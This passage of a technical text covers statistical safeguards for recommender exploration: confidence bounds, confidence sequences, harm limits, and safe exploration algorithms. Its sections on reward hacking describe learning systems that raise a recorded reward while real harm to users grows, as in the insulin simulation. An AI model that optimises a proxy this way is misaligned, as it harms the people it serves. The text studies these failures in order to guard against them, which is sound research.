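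An operator deciding whether to deploy a policy needs to know how bad it could plausibly be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, turned weighted rewards into a high-confidence lower bound, a figure that the policy's true average reward exceeds with a stated probability. They started from the empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil. If n independent weighted rewards lie between 0 and b, with average X̄ and sample variance V, then with probability at least 1 − δ

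true reward ≥ X̄ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The first deduction covers ordinary variation. The second covers rare, very large values that might be missing from the sample.

For N, b is 2,000, n is a million, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With an estimate of 55%, V is about 1,100. The deductions are 9.0 and 1.7 percentage points, so the lower bound is 44.3%. This is above the baseline's 40%, so the operator can deploy the policy. With an estimate of 45%, the lower bound is 35.1%, and the policy fails the test. If 45% is N's true rate, the policy fails even though it is better than the baseline. Hoeffding's inequality, an older bound that uses only the range b and ignores the variance, would deduct 245 points from either estimate.

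The bound covers only completed views, so N would pass just as easily even if it caused the dieting harm at the rate assumed earlier, 5,000 cases a day.

A smaller change is much easier to evaluate. If a policy shows N in 1% of slots and the baseline's choice in the rest, N's weight falls from 2,000 to 20, and the baseline's items have weights close to 1. If N's completion rate is 55%, the estimate for the whole policy is 40.15% and the lower bound is 39.97%. One day of data is more than enough to show that the policy keeps at least 95% of the baseline's reward, but not enough to show that it beats the baseline.

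Thomas and colleagues' own contribution deals with weights that could be enormous but almost never are. They recorded 100,000 runs of 20 steps each in a standard test problem, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The largest possible weighted reward was about 2.5 billion, but the largest they saw was about 316. The average was 0.191, and the true value must lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound on the true value of about −5.8 million, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gave one of about −130,000.

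They therefore reduced every weighted reward above a threshold c to c before averaging. This cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average is also a lower bound on the true one. Clipping would bias an estimate of the average, but it doesn't invalidate the lower bound. With the best threshold, around 100, the lower bound rose to 0.154. For N, a threshold below 2,000 makes no sense because every completed view has that weight.

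Thomas and colleagues also tested the method in a simulator that Adobe had fitted to data from a large company's website. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times per user, and about 0.38% of choices led to a click. The new policy was about 12% better than the old one, but the bound needed two million simulated users to establish any improvement at 95% confidence. A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day would need about a week to collect that much data, and smaller services may never collect enough. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that the bounds can also require prohibitive amounts of data in robotics, and proposes bootstrap methods instead, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the log. These methods give tighter intervals, but their stated confidence is only approximate.

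### Using the same data twice

The inequality assumes that someone fixed the policy before looking at the data. It fails badly if the data also shaped the policy.

Suppose a training program can recognise each logged user from her features. On the first day, 15,000 people completed one of the new videos. The program learns a policy that shows each of them the video she completed and gives everyone else the baseline's choice. Each of those completed views has a weight of 2,000, so together they add 15,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 30 completed views per impression. The estimate is about 3,000%, and the lower bound is nearly as high, even though the policy does exactly what the baseline does on new users.

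Averaging the weights would expose this case, because the average would be about 31 instead of 1, but milder versions are harder to notice. Self-normalisation hides the problem by bringing the estimate back below 100%. The usual remedy is to split the log. Kiyohara and colleagues train on one part and test the safety constraint on the other, but they consult the second part at every training step to decide how cautious the policy should be, so information about it can leak into the result. Thomas and colleagues also split their data, choosing the threshold c on a twentieth of it and calculating the bound on the rest.

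*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) recomputes the bound after every impression, using the same data that trains the policy. Its safety theorem relies on the fixed-policy inequality and applies to one moment at a time, so it doesn't guarantee safety over the whole run.

### Checking more than once

A 95% confidence bound may be wrong one time in 20. If an operator makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Successive checks on one growing log share data, so the chance is lower than 64%, but it can still exceed 5%.

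If the bound for N is 35% after one day, it is reasonable to wait another day and recalculate it. In their advertising simulation, Thomas and colleagues got a first bound that showed only a minor improvement, so they collected data from three million more simulated users and recalculated. The second bound has 95% confidence only if the decision to continue did not depend on the first. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose a performance floor and an error probability δ, and their algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. They then run the algorithm repeatedly to produce a series of improvements. Because the guarantee applies to each policy separately, the chance of at least one error in the series can exceed δ.

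One crude solution is to divide the permitted error probability among the checks. For 20 checks, each would have to be correct with probability 99.75%. N's estimate of 55% would then have a lower bound of 39.8% instead of 44.3%, and the test would reject a policy that is far better than the baseline. The operator also has to decide in advance how many checks to make.

A time-uniform bound avoids both problems because it holds at every sample size simultaneously. An ordinary interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at a sample size fixed beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the operator can check the results after each impression and stop whenever she likes.

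Karampatziakis and colleagues build these sequences from a betting game. An imaginary sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a claimed value, such as a completion rate of only 40% for N. If the claim is true, one impression in 5,000 should be a completed view of N. A bet that raises her wealth by 20% on each such impression and lowers it by 0.004% on every other one would then leave her expected wealth unchanged. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If it does reach 20, the operator can reject the claim with 95% confidence, however often they have checked the results. The confidence sequence consists of the values that this test has not rejected.

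If viewers complete N at a steady 55%, the sceptic's wealth passes 20 after about seven hours and reaches 25,000 by the end of the day. At a steady 45%, it is 2.8 after one day and 7.7 after two, and it passes 20 late on the third day. The empirical Bernstein bound would need a fourth day, and that date would have to be fixed in advance. Continuous checking appears to have no drawback in this comparison only because the empirical Bernstein bound is loose. In Karampatziakis and colleagues' experiments, an approximate interval valid at a single sample size was narrower than all of their confidence sequences.

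The sceptic may change her bets as she learns, provided each one depends only on earlier data. Bad bets widen the confidence sequence but don't invalidate it. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 100,000 observations each, the main method's error rate approached the permitted 5% from below, which suggests that the method is only slightly conservative.

Karampatziakis and colleagues propose using confidence sequences for **gated deployment**. The operator holds back the new policy while the old one serves users and generates the log. The operator deploys the new policy once the confidence sequence shows that it is better, and discards it if the sequence shows that it is worse. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a reward for naming the digit correctly. The new policy qualified for deployment after 657 observations, whereas a direct comparison that ran both policies needed 440,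 or 220 for each. If the new policy had been worse, gated deployment would have avoided the 220 observations in which the direct comparison used it.

That advantage depends on earlier exploration. The logging policy in the test gave each of the ten possible answers at least a 1% chance, so it in effect chose a tenth of its answers at random. If it had been running a feed, users would have received those random choices whether or not anyone had a new policy to test.

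Waudby-Smith and colleagues removed several restrictions from these sequences. The logging policy may change as it learns, as it does in Thompson sampling. The analyst doesn't need to know the largest possible weight, so in the trial with the high-risk group the width depends mainly on the variation in the data and much less on the worst-case weight of 1,000. The new sequences also cover a policy whose value changes over time, and the whole distribution of rewards as well as its average. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses them to look for the best of several policies while data are still arriving.

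A time-uniform bound remains valid when an operator checks one policy repeatedly. If she retrains every night, however, she has a new policy each day, and across twenty policies the 64% chance of at least one error returns unless she divides the permitted error among them. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point to a less strict alternative, which controls the expected share of errors among the policies that pass.

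### Items missing from the log

Before the imaginary feed began its experiment, it had never shown N. IPS then estimates N's completion rate at zero, because it adds up no rewards at all. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound stays valid in this situation. A missing item counts as earning nothing, and since rewards are never negative, this can only make the estimate too low. (For a harm the error runs the other way, because a missing item counts as harmless.)

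Other estimators make different mistakes. Suppose we use the old log to evaluate a policy that gives half its slots to the baseline's choices and half to N. IPS estimates 20%. Self-normalisation estimates 40%, because it treats N as performing as well as the baseline. The doubly robust estimator uses the model's prediction for N, and the log has no data to correct that prediction.

Support can be missing to different degrees. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) distinguishes deficient actions, which the logging policy never chooses for certain users, from new actions, which it never chooses for anyone. Methods designed for deficient actions can learn from the users who did receive those actions, but they fail for new actions. In the extreme case, the logging policy is deterministic and has only one possible choice for each user, as in an ordinary ranking system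 that always puts its highest-scoring item first. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), all existing estimators fail drastically in this case.

Recent papers propose substitutes for the missing data. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* uses features of the items, so that a new cooking video's reward can be estimated from the records of older ones. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses logs from other domains, such as a country where the service has already shown the item. Both methods can work if the items or domains are similar enough, but an evaluator can't confirm that from the log at hand.

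Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, takes a more cautious approach and penalises policies that depend on poorly covered items. The paper concerns recommenders with two stages, in which a generator first picks a short list of candidates and a ranker then chooses among them. Replacing the generator changes which items the ranker can show at all, so it can leave a policy without support even if nobody has touched the ranker. CASP gives each policy the score

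estimated value − λ × support burden,

where the burden is the average squared importance weight under the logging policy and λ sets how much the operator dislikes relying on thin data. The burden has a statistical meaning, because the variance of IPS is at most the burden divided by n when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Chapagain tested this on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. The data don't record what the site showed to whom, so Chapagain had to invent the logging probabilities. A method that picked the policy with the highest doubly robust estimate reached 0.888, but about 65% of that policy's choices lay outside the support. CASP chose a policy with an estimate of 0.831 and almost no unsupported choices. The burden was 39.6 for CASP and about 660 million for the other method. Chapagain warns against reading that ratio literally, because the larger figure comes from replacing propensities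 of zero with one in a billion.

Common diagnostics did not reveal the problem. The largest observed weight was about 78 for both policies. The effective sample size, which measures how many equally weighted observations the log is equivalent to, was 352 for the unsupported policy and only 213 for CASP's. Both figures use only logged impressions, which never include an unsupported choice.

CASP has its own weakness because its penalty does not shrink as the log grows. In the running example, a policy that always shows N has a burden of 2,000, so at the λ of 0.05 used in the paper's main comparisons the penalty is 100, which no completion rate could offset. A lower bound would accept the same policy after one day at 55%. Chapagain recommends looking at a range of λ values. In most of the simulations another method found policies with slightly higher true value, and Chapagain claims only that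 CASP selects policies whose estimates are better supported.

### How many people have to see the item

None of these methods can correct a prediction about an item that nobody has seen. Once the feed shows the item, the precision of the IPS bound for a policy that always shows it depends almost entirely on how many people have seen it. Four days at N's present propensity and one day at four times that propensity both give about 2,000 showings and the same lower bound. The table gives the number of showings needed before the empirical Bernstein bound exceeds the baseline's 40%, assuming that the estimate equals the true rate.

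| True completion rate of N | Showings needed | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 285 | about 14 hours |
| 45% | 1,700 | 3 to 4 days |
| 41% | 32,000 | 64 days |

Better estimators and betting-based bounds reduce these numbers, but confirming a small improvement always requires many more people than confirming a large one. Spreading the same exploration over more items also loosens the bound on each item. If the feed divided its 50,000 random slots among 1,000 new videos instead of 100, each would get 50 showings a day, and an estimate of 55% would have a lower bound of only 9%.

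However, one log can be used for many evaluations. Any rule for picking one of the 100 new videos for each user will match the random choice in about 500 of the day's impressions. The operator can therefore compare thousands of rules without showing anyone another video, as long as she accounts for the number of comparisons. Testing the rules live would expose a new group of users to each one.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* treats exploration probabilities as something to choose with later evaluations in mind. An operator who knows which policies she may want to test can give more slots to the items on which those policies differ from the baseline, but she must do so before collecting the data.

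## What theory can say about harms nobody records

If a log doesn't record harm, it is consistent with any amount of harm. Suppose the imaginary feed's new videos harm nobody in one world and everyone who sees them in another, but viewers complete them equally often in both. The logs are then identical, so an algorithm that learns from them behaves the same way in both worlds, and every confidence bound computed from them is the same. A limit on harm therefore requires something from outside the log, such as an assumed link between reward and harm, a restriction on what the system may show, or a person who can recognise harm.

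### When reward and harm disagree

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a system can raise an imperfect reward without ever making the true outcome worse. They call two reward functions "hackable" if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. This definition can be applied to harm by treating freedom from harm as the true reward.

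Consider a bandit with three videos:

| Video | Completion rate | Harms per 10,000 showings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 |
| B | 50% | 8 |
| C | 20% | 10 |

Both columns put the videos in the same order, but when a policy mixes videos, a change that raises completions can also raise harms. Showing A half the time and C half the time gives a completion rate of 40% and causes 5.5 harms per 10,000 showings. Switching to B for everyone raises completions to 50% and harms to 8 per 10,000.

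Each policy for these videos is a point in a triangle with one video at each corner. Expected values are averages, so all policies with the same completion rate lie on a straight line across the triangle, as do all policies with the same harm. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, then from any point inside the triangle, some direction increases both completions and harm. This is ruled out only if the lines are parallel and harm falls as completions rise, or if one of the two quantities is the same for every policy. B's completion rate is three quarters of the way from C's to A's, so B would have to cause exactly 3.25 harms to rule it out. Two videos are too few to show the problem, because shifting the mixture toward more completions then either always reduces harm or always increases it.

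Skalse and colleagues prove this for any finite environment, including ones where a choice affects later situations. The proof requires the permitted policies to include an open set, which is a region, however small, where action probabilities can vary freely. Two reward functions that are unhackable on such a set must rank its policies in the same order, unless one of the functions is constant.

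Restricting the system to high-reward policies with a conservative constraint cannot guarantee anything about harm, because the policies within any fixed distance of the highest reward still include an open set. For example, a policy that shows A 98% of the time and C 2% of the time has a completion rate of 59.2% and causes 1.18 harms. One that shows A 96% of the time and B 4% of the time has a completion rate of 59.6% and causes 1.28 harms. Both are within a percentage point of the best possible completion rate, and the one with more completions causes more harm. The theorem also covers policies that nearly always make the same choice and explore a little.

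Finite sets of policies are an exception. If the operator only chooses between showing everyone A, everyone B or everyone C, more completions always mean less harm. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike has some imperfect reward that is safe to raise in this sense. In their example, a robot can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though this leaves out the kitchen. Rewarding it only for the attic isn't, because it would prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms. The theorem shows only that a safe reward exists, so an operator still has to find out whether completions are one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the smallest useful set, containing only a reference policy and the policy that is best for the current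 reward, and proves that the pair of rewards it studies is unhackable on that set.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a rise from 1.18 to 1.28 harms the same as a rise from 1 to 1,000, and they suggest that later work could ignore reversals below some threshold. The definition also counts policies that a learning system would probably never find. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that raising reward never raises harm, but an operator can't use it to estimate how often that happens in a real feed.

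### A cap on exploration

The simplest limit on unrecorded harm needs no link between harm and reward. Suppose exploration takes a share e of impressions, the baseline fills the rest, and harm per impression lies between 0 (none) and 1 (the worst possible). If the baseline's harm rate is h₀, then

harm rate ≤ (1 − e) × h₀ + e.

The first term assumes that exploration falls on randomly chosen slots and doesn't change how people react to the other videos. The last term assumes that every exploratory impression does the worst possible harm.

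With 5% exploration and a baseline harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit for the imaginary feed is 50,095 harms a day, about 145 times the 345 calculated from the feed's assumed figures. To guarantee that exploration at most doubles the harm, the feed would have to cut exploration to about 100 slots a day, or one daily showing of each new video. At that rate, it would take more than nine months to reach the 285 showings needed to confirm that a video with a 55% completion rate beats the baseline.

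The operator can lower the limit by checking videos before release. If reviewers can establish that no new video harms more than one viewer in 200, the last term shrinks from e to e/200, and the limit falls to 345 a day. Provided the reviewers are right, checking videos reduces that term as much as a 200-fold cut in exploration would.

A cap on total exploration, like the budget for lost reward, doesn't control which users receive the exploration. Controlling that would take a separate cap for each user.

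### Staying close to the baseline

A second limit applies when a policy changes how often it shows items that the baseline already shows. Let π₀(a) and π(a) be the baseline's and the new policy's probabilities of showing item a, and let h(a) be the expected harm from showing it. The rise in harm is

Σ [π(a) − π₀(a)] × h(a).

The differences in probability sum to zero, so subtracting the baseline's average harm from every h(a) changes nothing. Next, divide each difference by √π₀(a) and multiply each harm by the same amount. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sums of the squares, then gives

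rise in harm ≤ √χ² × σ,

where χ² = Σ [π(a) − π₀(a)]² / π₀(a).

Here σ is the standard deviation of h(a) across the baseline's showings, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy departs from the baseline. The divergence equals the average squared importance weight minus one, so an operator can calculate it from the two policies' probabilities without any data on harm.

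For example, raising a group of videos from 20% of slots to 28%, and reducing all others in proportion, gives a divergence of 0.04. If harm lies between 0 and 1 and averages 1 in 10,000 under the baseline, its standard deviation is at most about 0.01. Average harm can then rise by at most √0.04 × 0.01, or 20 in 10,000, to about 21 in 10,000.

That limit is 21 times the baseline rate, but no tighter limit follows from these two numbers alone. Suppose all the harm comes from one video, which harms everyone who sees it and fills one slot in 10,000 under the baseline. Raising it to 21 slots in 10,000 also gives a divergence of 0.04, and harm reaches the limit. Because the divergence is an average over all items, it can stay small even when an item that the baseline rarely shows becomes many times more common.

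Limiting each item's importance weight gives a much tighter bound on harm. If the new policy shows no item more than 1.2 times as often as the baseline does, harm cannot exceed 1.2 in 10,000, because each item contributes at most 1.2 times as much harm as before. If the new policy also shows no item more than 20% less often, the divergence is again at most 0.04. An operator who worries about unrecorded harm should therefore limit the largest weight as well as the average squared weight.

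Both limits require knowing the baseline's own harm rate, perhaps from a survey or a medical study. Without it, we know only that σ is at most 0.5, and a divergence of 0.04 then allows a rise of ten percentage points. Neither limit covers videos that the baseline never shows, because they make the weight and the divergence infinite. Only the cap on exploration applies to those videos.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same inequality to ask when a higher recorded reward guarantees a better true outcome. They assume that the two have a correlation r above zero across the situations and actions that the baseline produces. They then prove that

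gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in recorded reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the baseline. The proof splits the recorded reward into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r², and applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder.

Suppose expected completion rates vary across the baseline's showings with a standard deviation of 20 points. At a divergence of 0.04, no policy can raise the average by more than 4 points. The theorem guarantees a better true outcome only if completions rise by more than about 3.5 points when the correlation is 0.5, or by more than 3.98 when it is 0.1. A weak correlation therefore makes the theorem almost useless for small changes. The correlation also has to come from a sample in which someone measured the true outcome, which an operator with no record of harm doesn't have.

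### Harm that builds up

The limits on exploration and divergence apply to each impression separately. Someone might watch one extreme dieting clip without any effect and be harmed by the thirtieth. To cover such cases, the operator has to treat the whole sequence of videos as one choice. If each video choice has a divergence of 0.04 from the baseline, a sequence of 20 has a divergence of 1.04²⁰ − 1, or about 1.2. For 1,000 videos it is about 10¹⁷, which is too large for the limit to be useful. The cap on exploration also weakens over a sequence. At 5% exploration, a person who watches 20 videos has a 64% chance of seeing at least one exploratory video.

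Laidlaw and colleagues show how this goes wrong in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets insulin doses, the recorded reward prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin, and the true reward reflects the patient's health. A policy can give only slightly less insulin than the baseline at every dose and still bring patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

They compared penalties for departing from the baseline. The figures are median true rewards, in thousands, over five training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

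| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −72.6 |
| Trained on the recorded reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Chi-squared penalty on each dose | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on patients' states and doses together | −47.6 |

The penalty on each dose prevented the disaster but left patients slightly worse off than the baseline did. The penalty on states and doses together improved on the baseline, because it also covered the states that the doses led to. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on individual actions can guarantee a better true outcome when actions have later effects. In a bandit, where actions have no later effects, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

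For a feed, the corresponding state would include what a person has already watched, which an operator can log, and how she is doing, which it usually can't. The table also overstates how well each penalty works, because it gives the result for the strength that produced the highest true reward. An operator who does not record harm couldn't choose the strength that way.

### When someone measures harm

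If the log contains a measure of harm, an operator can treat it as a second reward and require any change to keep its average below a ceiling. A measure used this way is called a guardrail metric. The estimators for completions also work for harm, but the operator now needs an upper bound on its average.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) identifies two assumptions that algorithms for such constraints generally share. A single step can exceed the limit by only a bounded amount, and the system has a safe fallback that stays below the limit by a known margin. Under these assumptions, the system can explore with a known probability from the start. If the ceiling is 2 in 10,000 and the baseline's rate is 1 in 10,000, the margin is 1 in 10,000. The feed can then give exploration about 100 slots a day, even if every new video might harm everyone who sees it. The cap on exploration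 allowed the same number of slots when harm was allowed to double, but the feed can now expand exploration as evidence comes in.

If a video has a harm rate p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent showings is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a new video is shown 500 times in a day without any harm, we can therefore be 95% confident only that its harm rate is below about 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 showings without harm, or 60 days at 500 a day.

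A dangerous video can also look safe for a while. If each of the feed's 100 new videos harms one viewer in 200, each has an 8% chance of causing no harm in its first 500 showings, so about eight would still look safe after a day.

It helps to pool the new videos and measure their average harm rate. At 5% exploration, the feed stays under its ceiling of 2 in 10,000 if that average is at most 21 in 10,000. Establishing this takes about 1,430 showings without harm, or 15 days at 100 slots a day. If the true rate were one in 200, those showings would cause about seven harms, and the operator would probably never expand exploration. Measuring harm can thus allow 500 times as much exploration after about two weeks. This assumes that harm appears immediately, that the operator checks only once, and that later videos resemble those in the sample.

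Pooling bounds only the average rate of harm, however, and one video can be far worse than the rest. After a full day of 50,000 exploratory showings without harm, the pooled rate is below 0.6 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Each video accounts for only 500 of those showings, so its own rate could still be as high as 60 in 10,000.

Comparing two harm rates takes more data than ruling one out. A standard test with 80% power and a 5% error rate needs about 235,000 showings under each policy to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000. If harm is measured by a survey that only one viewer in 100 answers, ruling out a rate takes 3 million showings instead of 30,000, even if the people who answer are typical of everyone else. The dieting viewer's harm also takes a month to develop, and the feed keeps showing the video in the meantime.

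Measured harm is also a proxy, since a survey can miss people who leave the service and a count of complaints can miss people who never complain. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to measured and actual harm as well as to completions and harm, so a system that reduces measured harm may increase actual harm. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights.

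### Items with no record of harm

Inverse propensity scoring counts unseen items as zero. This gives a cautious estimate of completions, but it can make a harmful policy look safe because the estimate omits any harm from those items.

Suppose that a policy gives half its slots to the baseline's choices and half to a new video, N, and that the only log available is from before the feed had shown N. The weighted estimate is 0.5 harms per 10,000 impressions. The policy appears to halve the baseline's harm rate, though N may harm everyone who sees it. Self-normalisation raises the estimate to 1 in 10,000, because it effectively gives N the same harm rate as the baseline's videos.

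The safe correction is to treat every impression of an unseen item as doing the worst possible harm and add the share of such impressions to the upper limit. The limit is then about 50% for this policy and about 1% for a policy that gives N 1% of slots. The cap on exploration restricts this added share, and it is the only limit on harm from unseen items because the log covers only familiar ones.

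Another correction applies the lower bound of Thomas and colleagues to freedom from harm. An unseen item then counts as certain harm, which errs on the side of safety, but the bound can be very loose. If the feed shows N 500 times in a day and nobody is harmed, their simpler empirical Bernstein bound puts freedom from harm under a policy that always shows N at no less than 86%, so harm could be as high as 14%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% from the same 500 showings. The gap is mostly because the weighted estimate also varies with how many of the million slots happened to go to N.

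Unseen items may be more harmful than the ones in the log, because moderators or an earlier filter may have kept some of them out after judging them dangerous. A policy that starts to show those items would be showing the ones about which the log is least informative.

### Who is worse off

An average can improve while many people lose. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studied the fraction of people for whom a change turns a good outcome into a bad one. Suppose each user either has a good month on the service or doesn't, and an experiment finds good months for 40% of users under the old policy and 45% under the new one. Each person received only one of the two policies, so nobody knows how she would have fared under the other. These two populations would produce the same results:

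| Outcome under old and new policy | Nobody loses | As many lose as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Good under both | 40% | 0% |
| Good, then bad | 0% | 40% |
| Bad, then good | 5% | 45% |
| Bad under both | 55% | 15% |

Between 0 and 40% of users may be worse off, and even an infinitely large experiment could not narrow this range by itself. Kallus proves that the data determine the exact fraction only in degenerate cases, where, for almost every kind of user, the outcome under at least one policy is certain.

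Information about users narrows the possible range for the share made worse off. Suppose the users form two equal groups, and the new policy lowers the rate of good months from 70% to 50% in the first group and raises it from 10% to 40% in the second. The overall rates are still 40% and 45%. Between 20% and 50% of the first group are worse off, as are between 0% and 10% of the second. Across all users, the share is between 10% and 30%, so the new policy must have hurt some of them even though the average rose.

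Kallus applied this to a real experiment in France, in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether they found a new job within six months. Switching from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average rate. Without information about the participants, the data were consistent with nobody losing from the switch. When that information was included, the lower bound on the share of people harmed rose above zero, and its confidence interval excluded zero. Some people would therefore fail to find work under the public programme who would have found it under the private one, though the method can't identify them.

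For rare harms the range is much narrower. If one user in 10,000 suffers harm under each policy, the fraction harmed only by the new one lies between 0 and 1 in 10,000. An operator who keeps a reliable count of a rare, severe harm can therefore put an upper bound on the number of new victims, although the new policy may harm entirely different people from the old one. The wide range is a problem for common outcomes such as satisfaction or sleep, which guardrail metrics often track.

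### Harm that nobody can undo

Bandit algorithms learn from mistakes and make up for them later, an approach that fails if one mistake can cause permanent injury. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models this problem by giving each action a probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The system tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all rounds but never observes them. It can only ask a mentor, who is always available and reveals what he or she would do in the current situation. The paper also assumes local generalization, meaning that the mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the difference in risk grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations.

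Their first theorem shows that a mentor and local generalization are not enough to guarantee safety. If the share of rounds in which the system asks the mentor for help shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe also falls towards zero, even though the mentor would certainly avoid it. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each independently, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 30,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the system has to guess in almost every section and is wrong in about half of them. If the risk changes as fast as the theorem's example allows, each wrong choice carries a risk of less than one in 50,000. With nearly half a million wrong choices, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

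The positive theorem also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic. For some classes, the situations that arise must also not be too concentrated on a few points.

The algorithm weights each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those whose actions differ from the mentor's. It occasionally queries the mentor at random. It also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. Otherwise it follows one of the candidate policies. The weights keep mistakes rare, and each mistake carries little risk because the algorithm acts without the mentor only in familiar situations.

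As the number of rounds grows, the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question then both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) later proved a version with fewer questions but a somewhat higher bound on the risk. The table gives both results for a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

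| Features that describe a situation | Extra risk, 2024 | Questions, 2024 | Extra risk, 2025 | Questions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 3% | 32,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 250,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 | 53% | 530,000 |

With ten features, which is few for a feed, the system would ask a person about more than half of its impressions, and including the omitted factors would push the bound on risk above 100%. Reducing the 2024 figure for ten features to 1% would take about 10⁴² rounds. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it requires too many rounds and too much human help for any feed to rely on it.

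Unlike the other results, this one does not require harm to appear in any log, because all the information about danger comes from the mentor. For the dieting clip, the mentor might be a clinician who decides which users should not see it. The guarantee is only relative to her judgement, and Plaut and colleagues say that if no reliably safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Local generalization is also a strong assumption here. A user with an eating disorder may look just like other users in the features that a feed records, and the system would then treat her as familiar and not ask the mentor.

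The 2025 paper extends the result to systems whose actions change later situations and which must also earn a high reward. It uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why these systems need help. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Without help, no algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the only way to learn about an action is to try it.

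Liaw and Plaut considered a system that has no mentor but can always decline to act without loss. In a feed, the system could decline by showing the baseline's choice, if that were known to be harmless. They also dropped the assumption of a worst possible harm, on which the caps and divergence limits depend, so the loss from acting may grow without limit as situations become less familiar. Suppose a situation at distance 2 from familiar ones occurs half the time, one at distance 4 a quarter of the time, one at distance 8 an eighth of the time, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, which is therefore infinite. If the loss grows in proportion to distance, an algorithm that always acts in the first round has an infinite expected loss from that round alone.

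Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops where the evidence shows that acting does harm. Its average regret per round approaches zero when situations come from a fixed distribution, though the bound worsens exponentially with the number of features. Unlike the systems with a mentor, it must observe the loss after it acts, so it offers no protection against a harm that nobody records. Liaw and Plaut also prove that no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero if every situation is far from anything familiar, and they conclude that the system should then always decline to act.

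## Safe exploration algorithms tested in simulation

Researchers usually test a learning system on simulated users before real ones. Whoever writes the simulation sets the true value of every item, so they know exactly when a policy falls below the baseline, whereas the operator of a live feed has only estimates. Simulation also lets researchers test a complete system, which has to train a new policy, check it and decide when to deploy it.

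### Switching once the new policy looks better

Jagerman and colleagues call their method the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA). It runs the baseline and trains a copy of it in the background. For each user, it goes through four steps:

1. The deployed policy picks an item, and SEA logs the item, its propensity and the reward.
2. SEA adjusts the copy so that it chooses rewarded items more often, with a larger adjustment for items that had a low propensity.
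3. From the whole log, SEA calculates a lower bound on the copy's average reward and an upper bound on the deployed policy's.
4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, SEA deploys the copy and goes on training.

Suppose training in the imaginary feed produces a policy that always shows N. After one day, N's estimate is 55% and its lower bound is 44.3%. That is above the baseline's upper bound, which is below 42%, so SEA would give N every slot. SEA explores only through such switches. After a switch, the log collects responses to items that the baseline rarely chose. Jagerman and colleagues acknowledge that SEA may never explore beyond the policy it started with.

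Their standard is stricter than the conservative constraint. At every moment, the average reward so far must be at least the baseline's, with no allowance for losses.

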